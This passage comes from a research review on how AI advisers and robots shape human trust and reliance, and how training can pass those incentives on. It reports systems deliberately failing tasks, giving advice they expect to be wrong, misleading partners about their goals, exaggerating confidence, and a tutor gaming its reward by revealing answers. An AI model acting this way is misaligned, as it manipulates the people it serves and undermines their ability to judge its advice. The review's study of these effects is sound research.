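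*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a follow-up experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a system's perfectly calibrated confidence and could change their guess. The researchers controlled how well that confidence aligned with people's own impressions by biasing which cards they saw. When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

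The people in that comparison saw differently biased selections of cards, so the confidence scores may not explain the whole difference. In a cleaner test, two groups saw the same kind of cards, and one group saw recalibrated confidence scores. Recalibration improved decisions by only about 2 points, though Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from finer recalibration.

### Withholding information from people with limited attention

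People also have to spend effort taking information in. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study an adviser who wants a person to make a good decision but disregards the effort this takes. The person may ignore some of the information to save effort. They prove that giving full information is guaranteed to be best only when there is a single issue to learn about. With several issues, the adviser can sometimes improve the decision by leaving out information on one so that the person pays attention to another.

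Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management*, gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam where each answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain". The student loses more marks the further their answer is from the correct one. If attention takes the student little enough effort, the teacher does best to give full information. If it takes somewhat more effort, the teacher should present some of the true and false answers as uncertain. If it takes more effort still, the teacher should present uncertain answers as leaning towards true or false.

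Lipnowski and colleagues call these policies "downplaying" and "exaggerating", but in the model neither fools the student. The student knows the teacher's policy, so they understand that the teacher may label an uncertain answer "true". The labels are therefore simplifications, though they would be false statements to a student who took them literally, as people in the accept-or-solve model take stated confidence.

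An adviser also has to commit to a policy. Bloedel and Segal (2019) note in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* that an adviser who can't do so will exaggerate even when both sides want the same thing. With commitment, the best policy in their model sounds like ordinary good advice. According to UCLA Economics' summary, *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, the adviser gives a definite recommendation when the right choice is clear-cut and full information when it isn't. Leaving out detail about the clear cases encourages people to look harder at the rest.

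*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows how truthful advice can make decisions worse by discouraging people from checking. In its example, 10% of patients have a severe condition and gain 3 from treatment, 30% have a mild one and gain 1, and 60% lose 3. A doctor without AI runs some tests before deciding. An AI system then flags every severe case and no others, and the doctor treats the flagged patients. Treatment is now twice as likely to harm the remaining patients as to help them. Further tests no longer seem worthwhile, so the doctor stops testing and leaves these patients untreated.

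| | Without AI | With the truthful flag |
|---|---|---|
| Average benefit to patients | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of testing | 0.244 | 0 |
| Benefit minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Withholding the flag would raise the average benefit to patients by about a fifth. The flag harms only patients with the mild condition, some of whom the doctor would otherwise have found by testing. Chen and colleagues prove that truthful advice can't do this kind of harm when there are only two possible states of the world, such as ill or healthy, but that it can when there are three. They also prove that whenever such harm is possible, there is a way of making advice steadily more informative that makes decisions worse before making them better.

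Whether a system has an incentive to withhold the flag depends on how the developer scores effort. A score that counts only the benefit to patients would reward withholding it, while team utility, which subtracts the person's effort, would reward showing it. With this example's measure of testing effort, truthful advice never lowers the benefit minus the effort. This is not true of every measure of effort, and Chen and colleagues give another example in which truthful advice lowers both the quality of the decision and the score after subtracting effort.

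## What a system does when trust carries over from one task to the next

People who work with the same system repeatedly remember how it did last time. If a developer scores the system on a whole series of tasks, doing worse on the current task can raise the total score by changing how much the person relies on the system later. Much of the research on this comes from robotics, where a person and a robot often do a series of small jobs together and the person can step in at any point.

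### Planning with a hidden level of trust

A robot can't observe trust directly, so its planner keeps an estimate, such as a 70% chance that the person's trust is high, and updates it from what the person does. If the person stops the robot from picking something up, the planner raises its estimate of the chance that trust is low. The planner usually uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of a series of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. The POMDP needs a reward for each outcome and a behaviour model that describes how trust changes after each success or failure and how likely the person is to rely on the robot at each level of trust.

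Call the current estimate of trust b. The planner chooses the action a that maximises

r(b, a) + γ · E[V(b′)].

Here r(b, a) is the team's expected reward on the current task, b′ is the estimate of trust afterwards, and V(b′) is the most the team can then expect to earn on the remaining tasks. The discount γ, at or just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The V term, which disappears on the last task, creates the incentive to shape reliance because it adds value to any action that moves trust to a level from which the team can expect more reward later.

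A planner calculates the best actions for a given reward and behaviour model. Its choices are therefore good evidence of what an objective rewards, but not of what a system would learn from ordinary training.

### Bottles before the wine glass

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built such a planner for a robot arm that clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. When the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team's reward depends on what happens.

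| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The behaviour model was based on data from 222 people online, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. People with less trust stepped in more often, especially for the glass.

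A robot that ignores trust starts with the glass because it is worth the most. Suppose people would always let the robot take the bottles, but would let it take the glass only 40% of the time at first and 70% of the time after watching it move the bottles. If the robot never fails, starting with the glass earns an average of 3 × 0.4 + 3 = 4.2 from these four objects, while leaving it until last earns 3 × 0.7 + 3 = 5.1. These percentages are illustrative, but the planner, which used the fitted model, also moved the bottles first.

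Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored trust, using 201 people online and 20 people with a real robot. When the robot planned around trust, people online stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. People with the real robot never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The team's total reward was also significantly higher in both experiments (p = 0.006 online and p = 0.004 with the real robot). The robot always succeeded, so the highest possible total was 8 and every intervention lost the value of that object.

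Reliance differed significantly between the two robots, but average trust did not. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones, so the robot that started with the glass gained a lot of trust from the people who let it continue. The other robot did better by reaching for the glass after it had built up trust.

This is good evidence that steering reliance can help a real team, and the robot did it honestly, by doing easy jobs well. But more reliance was always better here because the robot never failed. By the reward table, letting the robot take the glass is better than stepping in only if the robot succeeds more than 75% of the time, and moving a plastic bottle is weak evidence that it will. A robot whose planner overestimated its skill with glasses would earn the same trust by moving bottles, and that trust would lead to more broken glasses.

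### Failing on purpose

In a separate simulation, Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass. Letting it try earned an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person needed to step in. The planner's first solution had the robot reach for the glass at the start, when people were most likely to stop it.

The researchers then let the robot fail on purpose at any object and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The planner started with the can to find out how much the person trusted the robot. If the person stepped in, trust was already low and the robot did not need to lower it. If the person let the robot continue, the robot deliberately failed at the bottles before reaching for the glass. By then, the person was likely to stop it.

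With the smaller bottle reward, failing at all three bottles gives up 0.9. Compared with reaching for the glass straight away, this raises the expected reward if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in for the glass (0.9 / 7.8). With the original reward, it would give up 3 and need an increase of about 38 points. Deliberate failure is therefore most attractive when the easy tasks carry small rewards and a later mistake carries a large penalty.

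Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust, so maximising trust doesn't always give the best team result. The comparison doesn't show how much the deliberate failures added, because that would require comparing the policy with the best one that never fails on purpose. The researchers had also included deliberate failure in the planner's list of options, so the tactic didn't originate with the planner. The simulation doesn't show that real people would respond as the model predicts.

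The robot arm also couldn't speak, so it couldn't warn people that it would probably drop the glass. A planned failure is a wasteful substitute for that warning, whether or not it counts as manipulation. An adviser that can use language has better options. For example, Srinivasan and Thomason tested an AI that gave reasons why it might be wrong when people trusted it too much.

### Giving the opposite advice

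Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a case where the planner gave advice it expected to be wrong. They simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear, which takes time. Combining injury and lost time with the weights in the simulation gives these costs:

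| | Person wears gear | Person doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

The person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust. Trust rises when the advice matches what they find at the site and falls when it doesn't, with a mistake counting twice as much as a success. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what people do when they don't follow the advice. One is that people decide for themselves, using a rough estimate of the danger, and the other is that they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

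Suppose a person's trust is one third, the robot is certain there is a threat, and people who distrust the robot do the opposite of what it recommends. If it recommends gear, the person wears it a third of the time, and the average penalty is 94. If it recommends no gear, they wear it two thirds of the time, and the average penalty falls to 77. After the no-gear advice, the person finds the threat and sees that the advice was wrong. This lowers their trust further, so recommending the opposite of the better action works even more often at the next site.

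The planner exploited this by giving opposite advice when trust was below about one half. At that boundary, it pushed trust down rather than up because mistakes change trust faster than successes do. In simulations with an accurate robot, average trust fell from 0.33 to 0.22 over the mission. The team's average reward was slightly higher when trust started at 0.33 (−768) than when it started at 0.67 (−798).

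When the planner assumed that distrustful people decide for themselves, it never gave opposite advice. Bad advice would only have misled the people who still followed it, so more trust always helped when the robot was accurate. But when Guo and colleagues had the planner treat the person's danger estimate as the accurate one, it favored low trust. This matches the earlier formula for team accuracy, in which more reliance raises the score only if the system is better than the person.

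### The price of a reward for trust

To discourage opposite advice, Guo and colleagues added a trust-seeking reward, a bonus whenever the recommendation matches what is at the site. The bonus at site k is 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)), which falls from about 30 at the first site to 0.04 at site 15. This favours earning trust early and focusing on the task later. With the bonus, the planner gave honest advice in most situations while several sites remained, but it still gave distrustful people opposite advice at the last site.

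The next table shows the average team reward, excluding the bonus, for an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33. Final trust is in brackets.

| Robot assumes distrustful people | They actually | Task reward only | Trust-seeking reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | Do the opposite | −768 (0.22) | −833 (0.35) |
| Do the opposite | Decide for themselves | −809 (0.22) | −763 (0.35) |
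| Decide for themselves | Do the opposite | −878 (0.48) | −877 (0.48) |
| Decide for themselves | Decide for themselves | −711 (0.48) | −713 (0.48) |

When people actually did the opposite, as the robot predicted, the trust-seeking reward lowered team reward by 65 units, or about 8%, and trust ended at 0.35, barely above where it began. When trust started at 0.67, the trust-seeking reward lowered team reward by only 3 units, from −798 to −801, and raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.63.

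Wrong assumptions about people caused larger losses. When people decided for themselves, a robot designed to assume they would do the opposite earned 98 units less than one designed with the correct assumption. When people did the opposite, a robot designed to assume they would decide for themselves lost 110 units. A developer who doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet should therefore assume that people decide for themselves, unless more than about 47% of them do the opposite. The trust-seeking reward recovers 46 of the 98 units lost by wrongly assuming that people will do the opposite.

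Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes use reverse psychology on each other, but didn't test whether people respond to robots this way. Doing the opposite makes sense if there are only two options and the advice is usually wrong. But the arrangement fails when someone new takes the advice at face value, because they will wear gear where there is no threat and go without it where there is one.

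The later *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) offers a way to limit the price in advance. The designer chooses a function Φ of the person's trust, and the robot's bonus at each step is γΦ(after) − Φ(before). Over N steps the discounted bonuses mostly cancel, leaving only

γ^N · Φ(end) − Φ(start).

The robot therefore can't collect extra reward by repeatedly losing and regaining the same trust. The designer can also cap the team's loss of task reward at a chosen amount by limiting how much Φ can vary at the end of the mission.

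In another simulated search, which again assumed that distrustful people do the opposite of what they are advised, a limit of 30 made the planner give honest advice at more levels of trust. Honest advice became the best choice at most levels only with a limit of 300. The actual loss can be smaller than the limit, but 300 is nearly three times the 110 lost in the worst outcome at one site.

The bonus can also reward moving trust towards a target instead of always raising it. This is closer to what *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) argues for, which is "trust satisficing", or seeking enough trust for the situation. But the designer must then decide how much trust is enough, which depends on how reliable the robot is at each task.

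### When the robot and the person want different things

Some of the clearest examples of robots exploiting trust come from settings where the robot and the person have different goals. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a robot and a person setting a table. They share the goal of getting more plates on it, but each also aims to leave the carrying to the other. The person doesn't know how strongly the robot aims to avoid carrying plates and tries to work it out from what the robot does.

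In one version, a robot working with a fully rational person carries two plates on each of two trips. With a person who trusts that its actions are straightforward, it carries only one plate, which suggests to the person that carrying plates lowers its reward. The person then carries two plates. The robot's reward rises from 2.4 to 2.8, while the person's falls from 4 to 2. A team score that added the two rewards would fall from 6.4 to 4.8, so that score would give the robot no reason to use this trick.

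Losey and Sadigh also ran an experiment in which 10 people and a virtual robot balanced a pendulum on a cart. The robot's objective rewarded keeping the pendulum upright and getting the person more involved. It followed a simple rule based on the planner and unbalanced the pendulum at the start to make the person take over. People put in more effort with this robot than with one that always helped, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They were also less likely to think this robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright, rating this 3.45 out of 7 compared with 5.60 for the other robot. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well.

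The researchers suggest that this could be useful in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can deprive patients of practice. If the patient wants to recover, involvement is part of the shared goal and the extra effort may be worthwhile. But the robot still gets that effort by misleading the patient about its goal, when it could ask the patient to take over.

Such influence may not last. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that when a robot's planner assumed people would always respond the same way, people learned to disregard the robot within 12 interactions. Their alternative planner also predicts how people will adapt. In a driving simulator, 20 people each met the autonomous car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The new planner kept influencing them throughout,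 but they found the car harder to predict.

In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) measured how this unpredictability affects trust. Thirty people drove alongside three versions of a merging car, meeting each one 20 times. People increasingly took advantage of a predictable car by refusing to let it in. They gave way more to an unpredictable one, but their median trust in it was 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the predictable car. They gave way to a version that switched between the two styles about as much as to the unpredictable car, and their median trust in it was 3.

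These results show that people change in response to a system that steers them. A team score calculated with a fixed model of human behaviour could therefore include benefits that disappear after a few interactions. The results don't show that a shared team score would favour unpredictability, because the drivers were competing for space on the road.

### Asking for help and adopting the person's priorities

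Some newer systems with more closely shared goals use gentler methods. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves and, unlike the table-clearing robot, can ask its supervisor for help. The team earns 3 points if the robot succeeds alone, 1 if it asks for help and 0 if the supervisor interrupts it, and loses 4 if it fails.

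The researchers fitted the behaviour model to 33 people and tested the planner on 18 others. The robot always attempted easy items, but it attempted hard ones only when the estimated chance of high trust was above about 73%, and otherwise asked for help. The median team score was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked, and people reported more trust in the robot that asked.

Steering trust offered hardly any benefit in this task. The robot succeeded with 75% of hard items, so an attempt the supervisor allowed earned 1.25 points on average. Supervisors allowed 94% of attempts at hard items when trust was high and 43% when it was low. A robot planning only for the next item would therefore attempt it when the chance of high trust exceeded about 73%, the same threshold the planner reached after taking later items into account. Almost all the benefit in the model comes from adapting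 to the supervisor's trust.

The size of the gain is less certain. By the model's estimates, the robot that never asked should have earned 1.02 points per hard item, and no strategy could have averaged more than 1.25. That limits the expected gain over 20 hard items to less than 5 points. The observed 15-point gap must be partly due to luck or to people behaving differently than the model predicts.

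In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested a planner that assumed distrustful people decide for themselves. The planner advised 54 students in a search task that, much like the one with protective gear, required balancing safety against time. One version learned how each student weighed the two and adopted the same priorities.

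Adopting people's priorities made little difference when the robot started with a good estimate of what people typically valued. Among the 24 people whose robot started without one, average trust was 0.65 when the robot adopted their priorities and 0.42 when it kept its own. People followed about 36 of 40 recommendations instead of 28, but the improvement in team performance, from 45.9 to 51.6, was not statistically significant. As with advisers that earn trust by agreeing with people, greater reliance did not clearly improve results.

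### How much depends on the assumed psychology

The system has an incentive to shape reliance even under weak assumptions about people, but how it acts on that incentive depends much more on the behaviour model. In the search simulation, changing one assumption about distrustful people switched the system from honest advice to opposite advice.

Deliberate failure also depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that people won't expect the robot to deceive them and will judge it by how capable it seems. Someone who knew that the robot sometimes dropped bottles on purpose would have less reason to conclude that it couldn't handle a glass. The model also uses a single level of trust for everything the robot does, whereas a real person might trust it with bottles but not with glasses. Including trust improved the model's fit to people's choices only slightly (a log-likelihood of −153.4, compared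 with −156.4 without trust).

The estimates from these models can also differ a lot between settings. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated an 82% chance that a person would start with high trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used the same type of model with 16 people and estimated a 94% chance of low initial trust, perhaps because the participants were older and had seen the robot fail during practice. A planner that carried its starting estimate from one job to the other would misjudge most people at first.

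Estimates are often weakest where trust is low, which is where raising it could help most. In the grocery task, asking for help with a hard item appeared to restore high trust 13% of the time, but the uncertainty was 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that their model captured low trust poorly because low trust occurred less often.

In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, robots that misjudged whether their partner liked or avoided risk earned less for the team, both with simulated partners and with real people. Testing with real people can therefore expose a bad model of how people behave. But the robot that dropped bottles on purpose and the one that gave opposite advice have worked only with simulated people, who followed rules the researchers had chosen or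 fitted.

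## Whether training passes the incentive on to the model

Unlike the planners that steered trust, a trained model learns only what its training updates reinforce, and those updates may not reinforce everything the objective rewards.

Whether training passes the incentive on to the model depends largely on whether the behaviour exploits a fixed response or changes the person. Suppose people accept any advice labelled 80% or higher. A system that learns to label more of its advice this way exploits a fixed response, because people react to the label as they always have. If a system instead agrees with people today so that they follow more of its advice next month, it changes them, and training can reinforce that behaviour only if it connects next month's score with today's advice.

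### Tracing the path through reliance

By the causal test from Everitt and colleagues, an adviser can have an incentive to control only what lies on a path from its advice to its score. If it meets each person once, the path is

advice and stated confidence → reliance → final decision → score.

The person's trust also affects their reliance, but they formed it before they saw the advice, so no arrow runs from the advice to trust. The adviser can have an incentive to control reliance but not trust. When the same person comes back, a longer path appears:

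today's advice → trust → tomorrow's reliance → tomorrow's decision → tomorrow's score.

This path matters only if training rewards advice on one case for the scores on later cases. If the developer scores each case separately, the advice may still change the person's trust, but only as a side effect.

Everitt and colleagues define a control incentive with a thought experiment in which the advice changes but only the person's reliance responds to the change. If the expected score then changes for every policy that maximises it, there is an incentive to control reliance.

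The test covers a single decision, but choosing a policy for a whole series of cases counts as a single decision. So if a developer trains systems on separate cases and then picks the one with the best total over a month, a system's effect on people's trust can again influence its score.

The table shows what training updates can reinforce in four set-ups.

| The system learns from | Exploiting a fixed response | Changing the person |
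|---|---|---|
| A frozen behaviour model | Yes | Only in ways the behaviour model describes |
| A behaviour model refitted between rounds | Yes | Not within a round, but choosing between versions can reward it |
| Conversations with simulated users | Yes | Within one conversation |
| Live users | Yes | Yes, if the score covers the same person's later decisions |

### A frozen behaviour model

Most of the team training described so far used a fixed behaviour model, and the framework from Gao and colleagues does too. It learns from past records how decisions turn out under each way of presenting the advice. For each new case, it favours the option with the lowest predicted loss, which includes the person's time. It assumes that what it shows people has no effect on later cases, so training doesn't reward it for a warning that makes them more careful next week.

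In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model against a frozen behaviour model and then tested it on real people. The task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. The language model listed features to look for but gave no verdict.

The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who saw explanations by three leading language models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. A behaviour model fitted to this data predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on new posts, close to the estimated maximum of 72.9%. When the researchers left out the explanations, its accuracy fell to 60.8%, so people's decisions depended heavily on how the explanations were worded.

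Shu and colleagues then trained the language model Qwen 3.6 with a reward of 1 + log q, where q is the predicted probability that a person will answer correctly. The reward could not fall below −5, and the training included small penalties for length and for diverging from the original model. They compared this method with three other ways of training the same model, in a test with 693 new people. The accuracies below are adjusted for differences between people and between posts.

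| What training rewarded | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions, predicted from real people's data | 63.7% |
| Correct decisions, predicted from a language model playing people | 55.1% |
| The model's own accuracy | 54.6% |
| Explanations that a language model preferred | 51.0% |

This is good evidence that training can pass on an incentive to shape real people's decisions, even when the behaviour model is frozen. How the trained model did this is less clear. An explanation can imply a verdict without stating one. For an AI-written post that included the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous", an explanation could suggest an AI author by pointing to the neatly balanced emotions, or a human author by pointing to the informal language. In the original data, people correctly identified AI-written posts 65.3% of the time when the explanation pointed to machine-like features, and 37.3%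 of the time when it pointed to human-like ones.

The model could therefore have raised its reward by hinting at the answer, which it was good at finding. The version trained for its own accuracy was right 85.7% of the time. If the hints were right for 85 posts in 100 and people followed them 70% of the time, people would be right about 64% of the time, roughly the observed figure. They would also be wrong on 70% of the posts with misleading hints. Shu and colleagues report accuracy separately for human and AI posts, but not for posts where the explanation hinted at the wrong answer, so the results don't show whether people got better at judging the posts or just followed hints.

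The training could not have rewarded changing people over time, because the behaviour model's only inputs were the post and the explanation. Training with a frozen behaviour model can reward this if the designer includes change over time in the model. The formula from Amin and colleagues includes such change, so training can reinforce copying people's mistakes even though the formula stays fixed.

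### Refitting on people who have used the system

People's responses change as they get used to a system, so a developer may collect new ones and refit the behaviour model. Each round of training then exploits the latest responses, which may change again before the next round.

Suppose the team does best when people accept advice that is right 70% of the time, but they accept only advice labelled 75% or higher. The first round of training teaches the system to label this advice 80%. People discover the exaggeration, subtract ten points from the label and start rejecting the advice. The refitted behaviour model includes this discount, so the next round raises the label to 90%, and the one after that raises it to 100%. By then people have learned not to believe the label, although no round rewarded making them suspicious.

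Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, study a related loop in which the developer retrains the adviser itself. A hospital that can't check every diagnosis might train each new model on what doctors decided after seeing the previous model's advice. Each new model starts out better than the last if doctors improved on the advice, and worse if they degraded it. The process settles when doctors no longer make the advice better or worse.

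To see what people do with such advice, Sühr and colleagues had 1,408 participants choose the most valuable set of items that fit within a weight limit. People improved on the advice of many of the models, and the researchers estimate that repeated refitting would settle at about 92% of the maximum value. But some people submitted solutions worse than the advice, even though the two were easy to compare, and paying them for better results didn't help.

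This training rewards agreement with past decisions, so it gives the model no reward for influencing people. It can still hide the effects of influence, because if doctors copy a model's mistakes, those mistakes become training labels and make the model appear accurate.

### Learners that shift their own future inputs

Training in separate rounds would reward changing people only if something connected the rounds. Krueger and colleagues found that such a connection is easy to introduce by accident. In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point but raises its next reward by one point. The researchers trained learners only for the immediate reward, so the learners should always have defected.

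Ordinary learners almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. With this change, learners often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Those that happened to cooperate benefited in the next round, which made them more likely to be copied.

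This happened even when replacement followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is partly because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes produced the same result without population-based training. In three of five runs, learners set to ignore future rewards kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

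An adviser could learn to build trust in the same way. People who have used an agreeable adviser for months may follow more of its advice. In data from those people, agreeable wording would coincide with high reliance, even if the wording of the current advice did not cause it. A company that tests several versions on different users for a month and keeps the best one also selects partly for the trust each version has built.

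Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed what users liked and who kept using it. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. Learners with accuracy above 60% caused more change than ordinary ones, while weaker learners caused less. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it doesn't show how much real users would change. But it suggests that testing a weak system could miss an incentive that a stronger one would act on.

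### Conversations with simulated users

Reinforcement learning over whole conversations can credit an early message for a result several turns later. If an assistant says at the start that it has checked its work, a simulated user may ask fewer questions, and training can reinforce making that claim. The claim's effect on the user ends with the conversation, because the next conversation starts with a fresh copy of the same user.

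To train CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues scored each possible reply by how the conversation might go after it. They simulated the next few turns several times, with the language model GPT-4o-mini as the user, and averaged the scores of the resulting conversations. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance of results and cost.

The task-success part of the score compares the final work with a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem, so convincing the simulated user that a wrong answer is right doesn't raise it. But doing so could still raise the engagement rating and reduce the penalty for long conversations.

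Later projects kept the general approach but changed the reward and the user. They include *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026).

| Project | Reward | Simulated user | How the researchers judged the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Task success and a rating, minus a penalty for text | A language model playing a role | Task results in simulation; ratings and time from 201 people |
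| Suh and colleagues | Ratings from two language models that know the user's goal | A language model playing a role, or one trained on real users' messages | Benchmark results; preferences of 283 people |
| *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* | Average rating per turn, from the simulated user or an outside judge | Several versions of a small language model | A satisfaction score |

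The results Wu and colleagues report for CollabLLM, their trained assistant, don't show whether people accepted wrong answers. People used it to write documents such as blog posts, which have no single right answer to check. It raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Training may also have reduced flattery, since one participant complained that the untrained assistant "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". On a separate set of ambiguous questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification 53% of the time, up from 16% before training.

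*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes measuring people's reliance on wrong answers by planting false information in a chatbot's responses and checking how far it influenced their final work. Running this test before and after training a chatbot for team results would show whether the training made people more likely to accept its mistakes.

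Tutoring gives a clear example of a reward for reliance. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) discusses an earlier system, TutorRL, which rewarded a tutor when a simulated student could solve a problem after talking to it. The student could still see the conversation while solving the problem, so the tutor could raise its reward by giving the student the answer. The team then succeeded even though the student had only followed the tutor, and the developers had to add a penalty for giving answers away.

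A model can also learn to exploit habits of simulated users that real people don't share. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that some simulated users agree with a model's errors, so the model can learn to win their approval without completing the task. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found a similar problem when it trained an agent with a simulated user whose replies hardly varied. The agent's training reward stayed high while its performance with a different simulated user got worse. An agent trained with more varied replies earned less reward, but its performance held up better.

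Suh and colleagues tested how well such training carries over to people. Training an assistant with a simulated, role-playing user raised its score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is no clear improvement. When the simulated user was a model trained on real users' messages, people preferred the resulting assistant 58.1% of the time.

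Using a larger model to play the user did not significantly improve the assistant, but using a larger model trained on real messages did. As simulated users become more realistic, assistants trained with them should work better for real people, but any persuasive habits those assistants learn are also more likely to work on them.

### Learning from live users

Live users remember earlier conversations and come back, so training on them can reinforce changing the person as well as exploiting how they already respond. It can also reward changing which people use the AI. If people who distrust an adviser stop using it, average reliance among the remaining users rises, even if nobody has changed their mind.

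The incentive is stronger when the user also provides the score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose judgments depend on a "cognitive state" that includes their beliefs, preferences and emotions. The system can change this state and so change how the person rates what it does.

In one example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so he rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one 100. If the system is trained to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings over three or more steps, its best policy is to always show him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a system can permanently change a person's state, and the average rating is higher after the change than it could be without it, the change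 becomes worthwhile over a long enough period.

Rewarding only the next step does not remove the problem. Clickbait raises clicks now but disappoints users later, so a system trained on immediate clicks will favour it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored training over longer periods. Similarly, an AI adviser's exaggerated confidence may win acceptance now but lose trust later, so short-term training favours it. Long-term training would account for the lost trust, but it would also reward slower ways of steering reliance, such as agreeing with people's mistakes.

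Ratings can also reward changing what people believe, as with the chatbots that learned to lie about bookings. A team score based on real outcomes is harder to exploit this way, but it can still reward changing how much a person trusts the AI if that trust affects later decisions.

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies for small invented examples in which they knew exactly how people would change. These examples show what such objectives reward, but a system trained on real users would first have to discover how to change those users.

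### The case that there is little to learn

Even if team scores reward steering, training may not teach the model much of it. Frozen behaviour models usually leave out long-term trust, and simulated users keep no memory between conversations. CollabLLM's training estimated effects only a few turns ahead. The near-even result with a role-playing user also suggests that much of what an assistant learns in simulation may have little effect on people.

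The signal is also weak. Suppose a change in wording makes people follow 2% more of the advice in later cases, and the system is 20 percentage points more accurate than they are. By the earlier formula, the team's accuracy rises by 0.4 points. If the team is right about 70% of the time, a developer comparing two versions would need roughly 105,000 later decisions from each to distinguish this gain from chance at two standard errors. If better advice raised the team's accuracy by 2.5 points, about 2,700 decisions from each would be enough. The benefit of better advice would therefore usually show up in training long before the benefit of trust.

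These are good reasons to doubt that the small experiments so far have taught systems to change people over time. They are less convincing as reasons to doubt that systems can learn to exploit fixed responses, because Shu and colleagues changed what real people decided using only one decision at a time from a frozen behaviour model. The argument about noise is also weaker at large scale. Each chatbot in Meta's test of heart reactions answered at least a million prompts. If the developer could record the outcomes of that many later decisions, it would have enough data to detect even the 0.4-point gain.

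## Telling calibration of reliance from manipulation of it

If a developer did record that many outcomes and found that a system had learned to change how much of its advice people follow, the developer would have to decide whether to keep the behaviour. The system can raise the team's score by helping people tell its good advice from its bad advice, which calibrates their reliance, or by getting them to accept its advice through false certainty, which seems to manipulate that reliance.

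Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about what distinguishes calibrating people's reliance from manipulating it. They have variously pointed to the results, the truth of the message, the person's awareness of the influence, the reasons the influence gives them and the aims behind it.

### Does reliance move towards whoever is right?

One test is whether people end up choosing the answer that is more likely to be right, their own or the AI's. Researchers usually apply it to cases where a person answers first and then sees conflicting advice from the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these cases into four outcomes. If the advice is right, switching to it is correct reliance on the AI, and keeping the first answer is incorrect self-reliance. If the first answer is right, keeping it is correct self-reliance, and switching is over-reliance.

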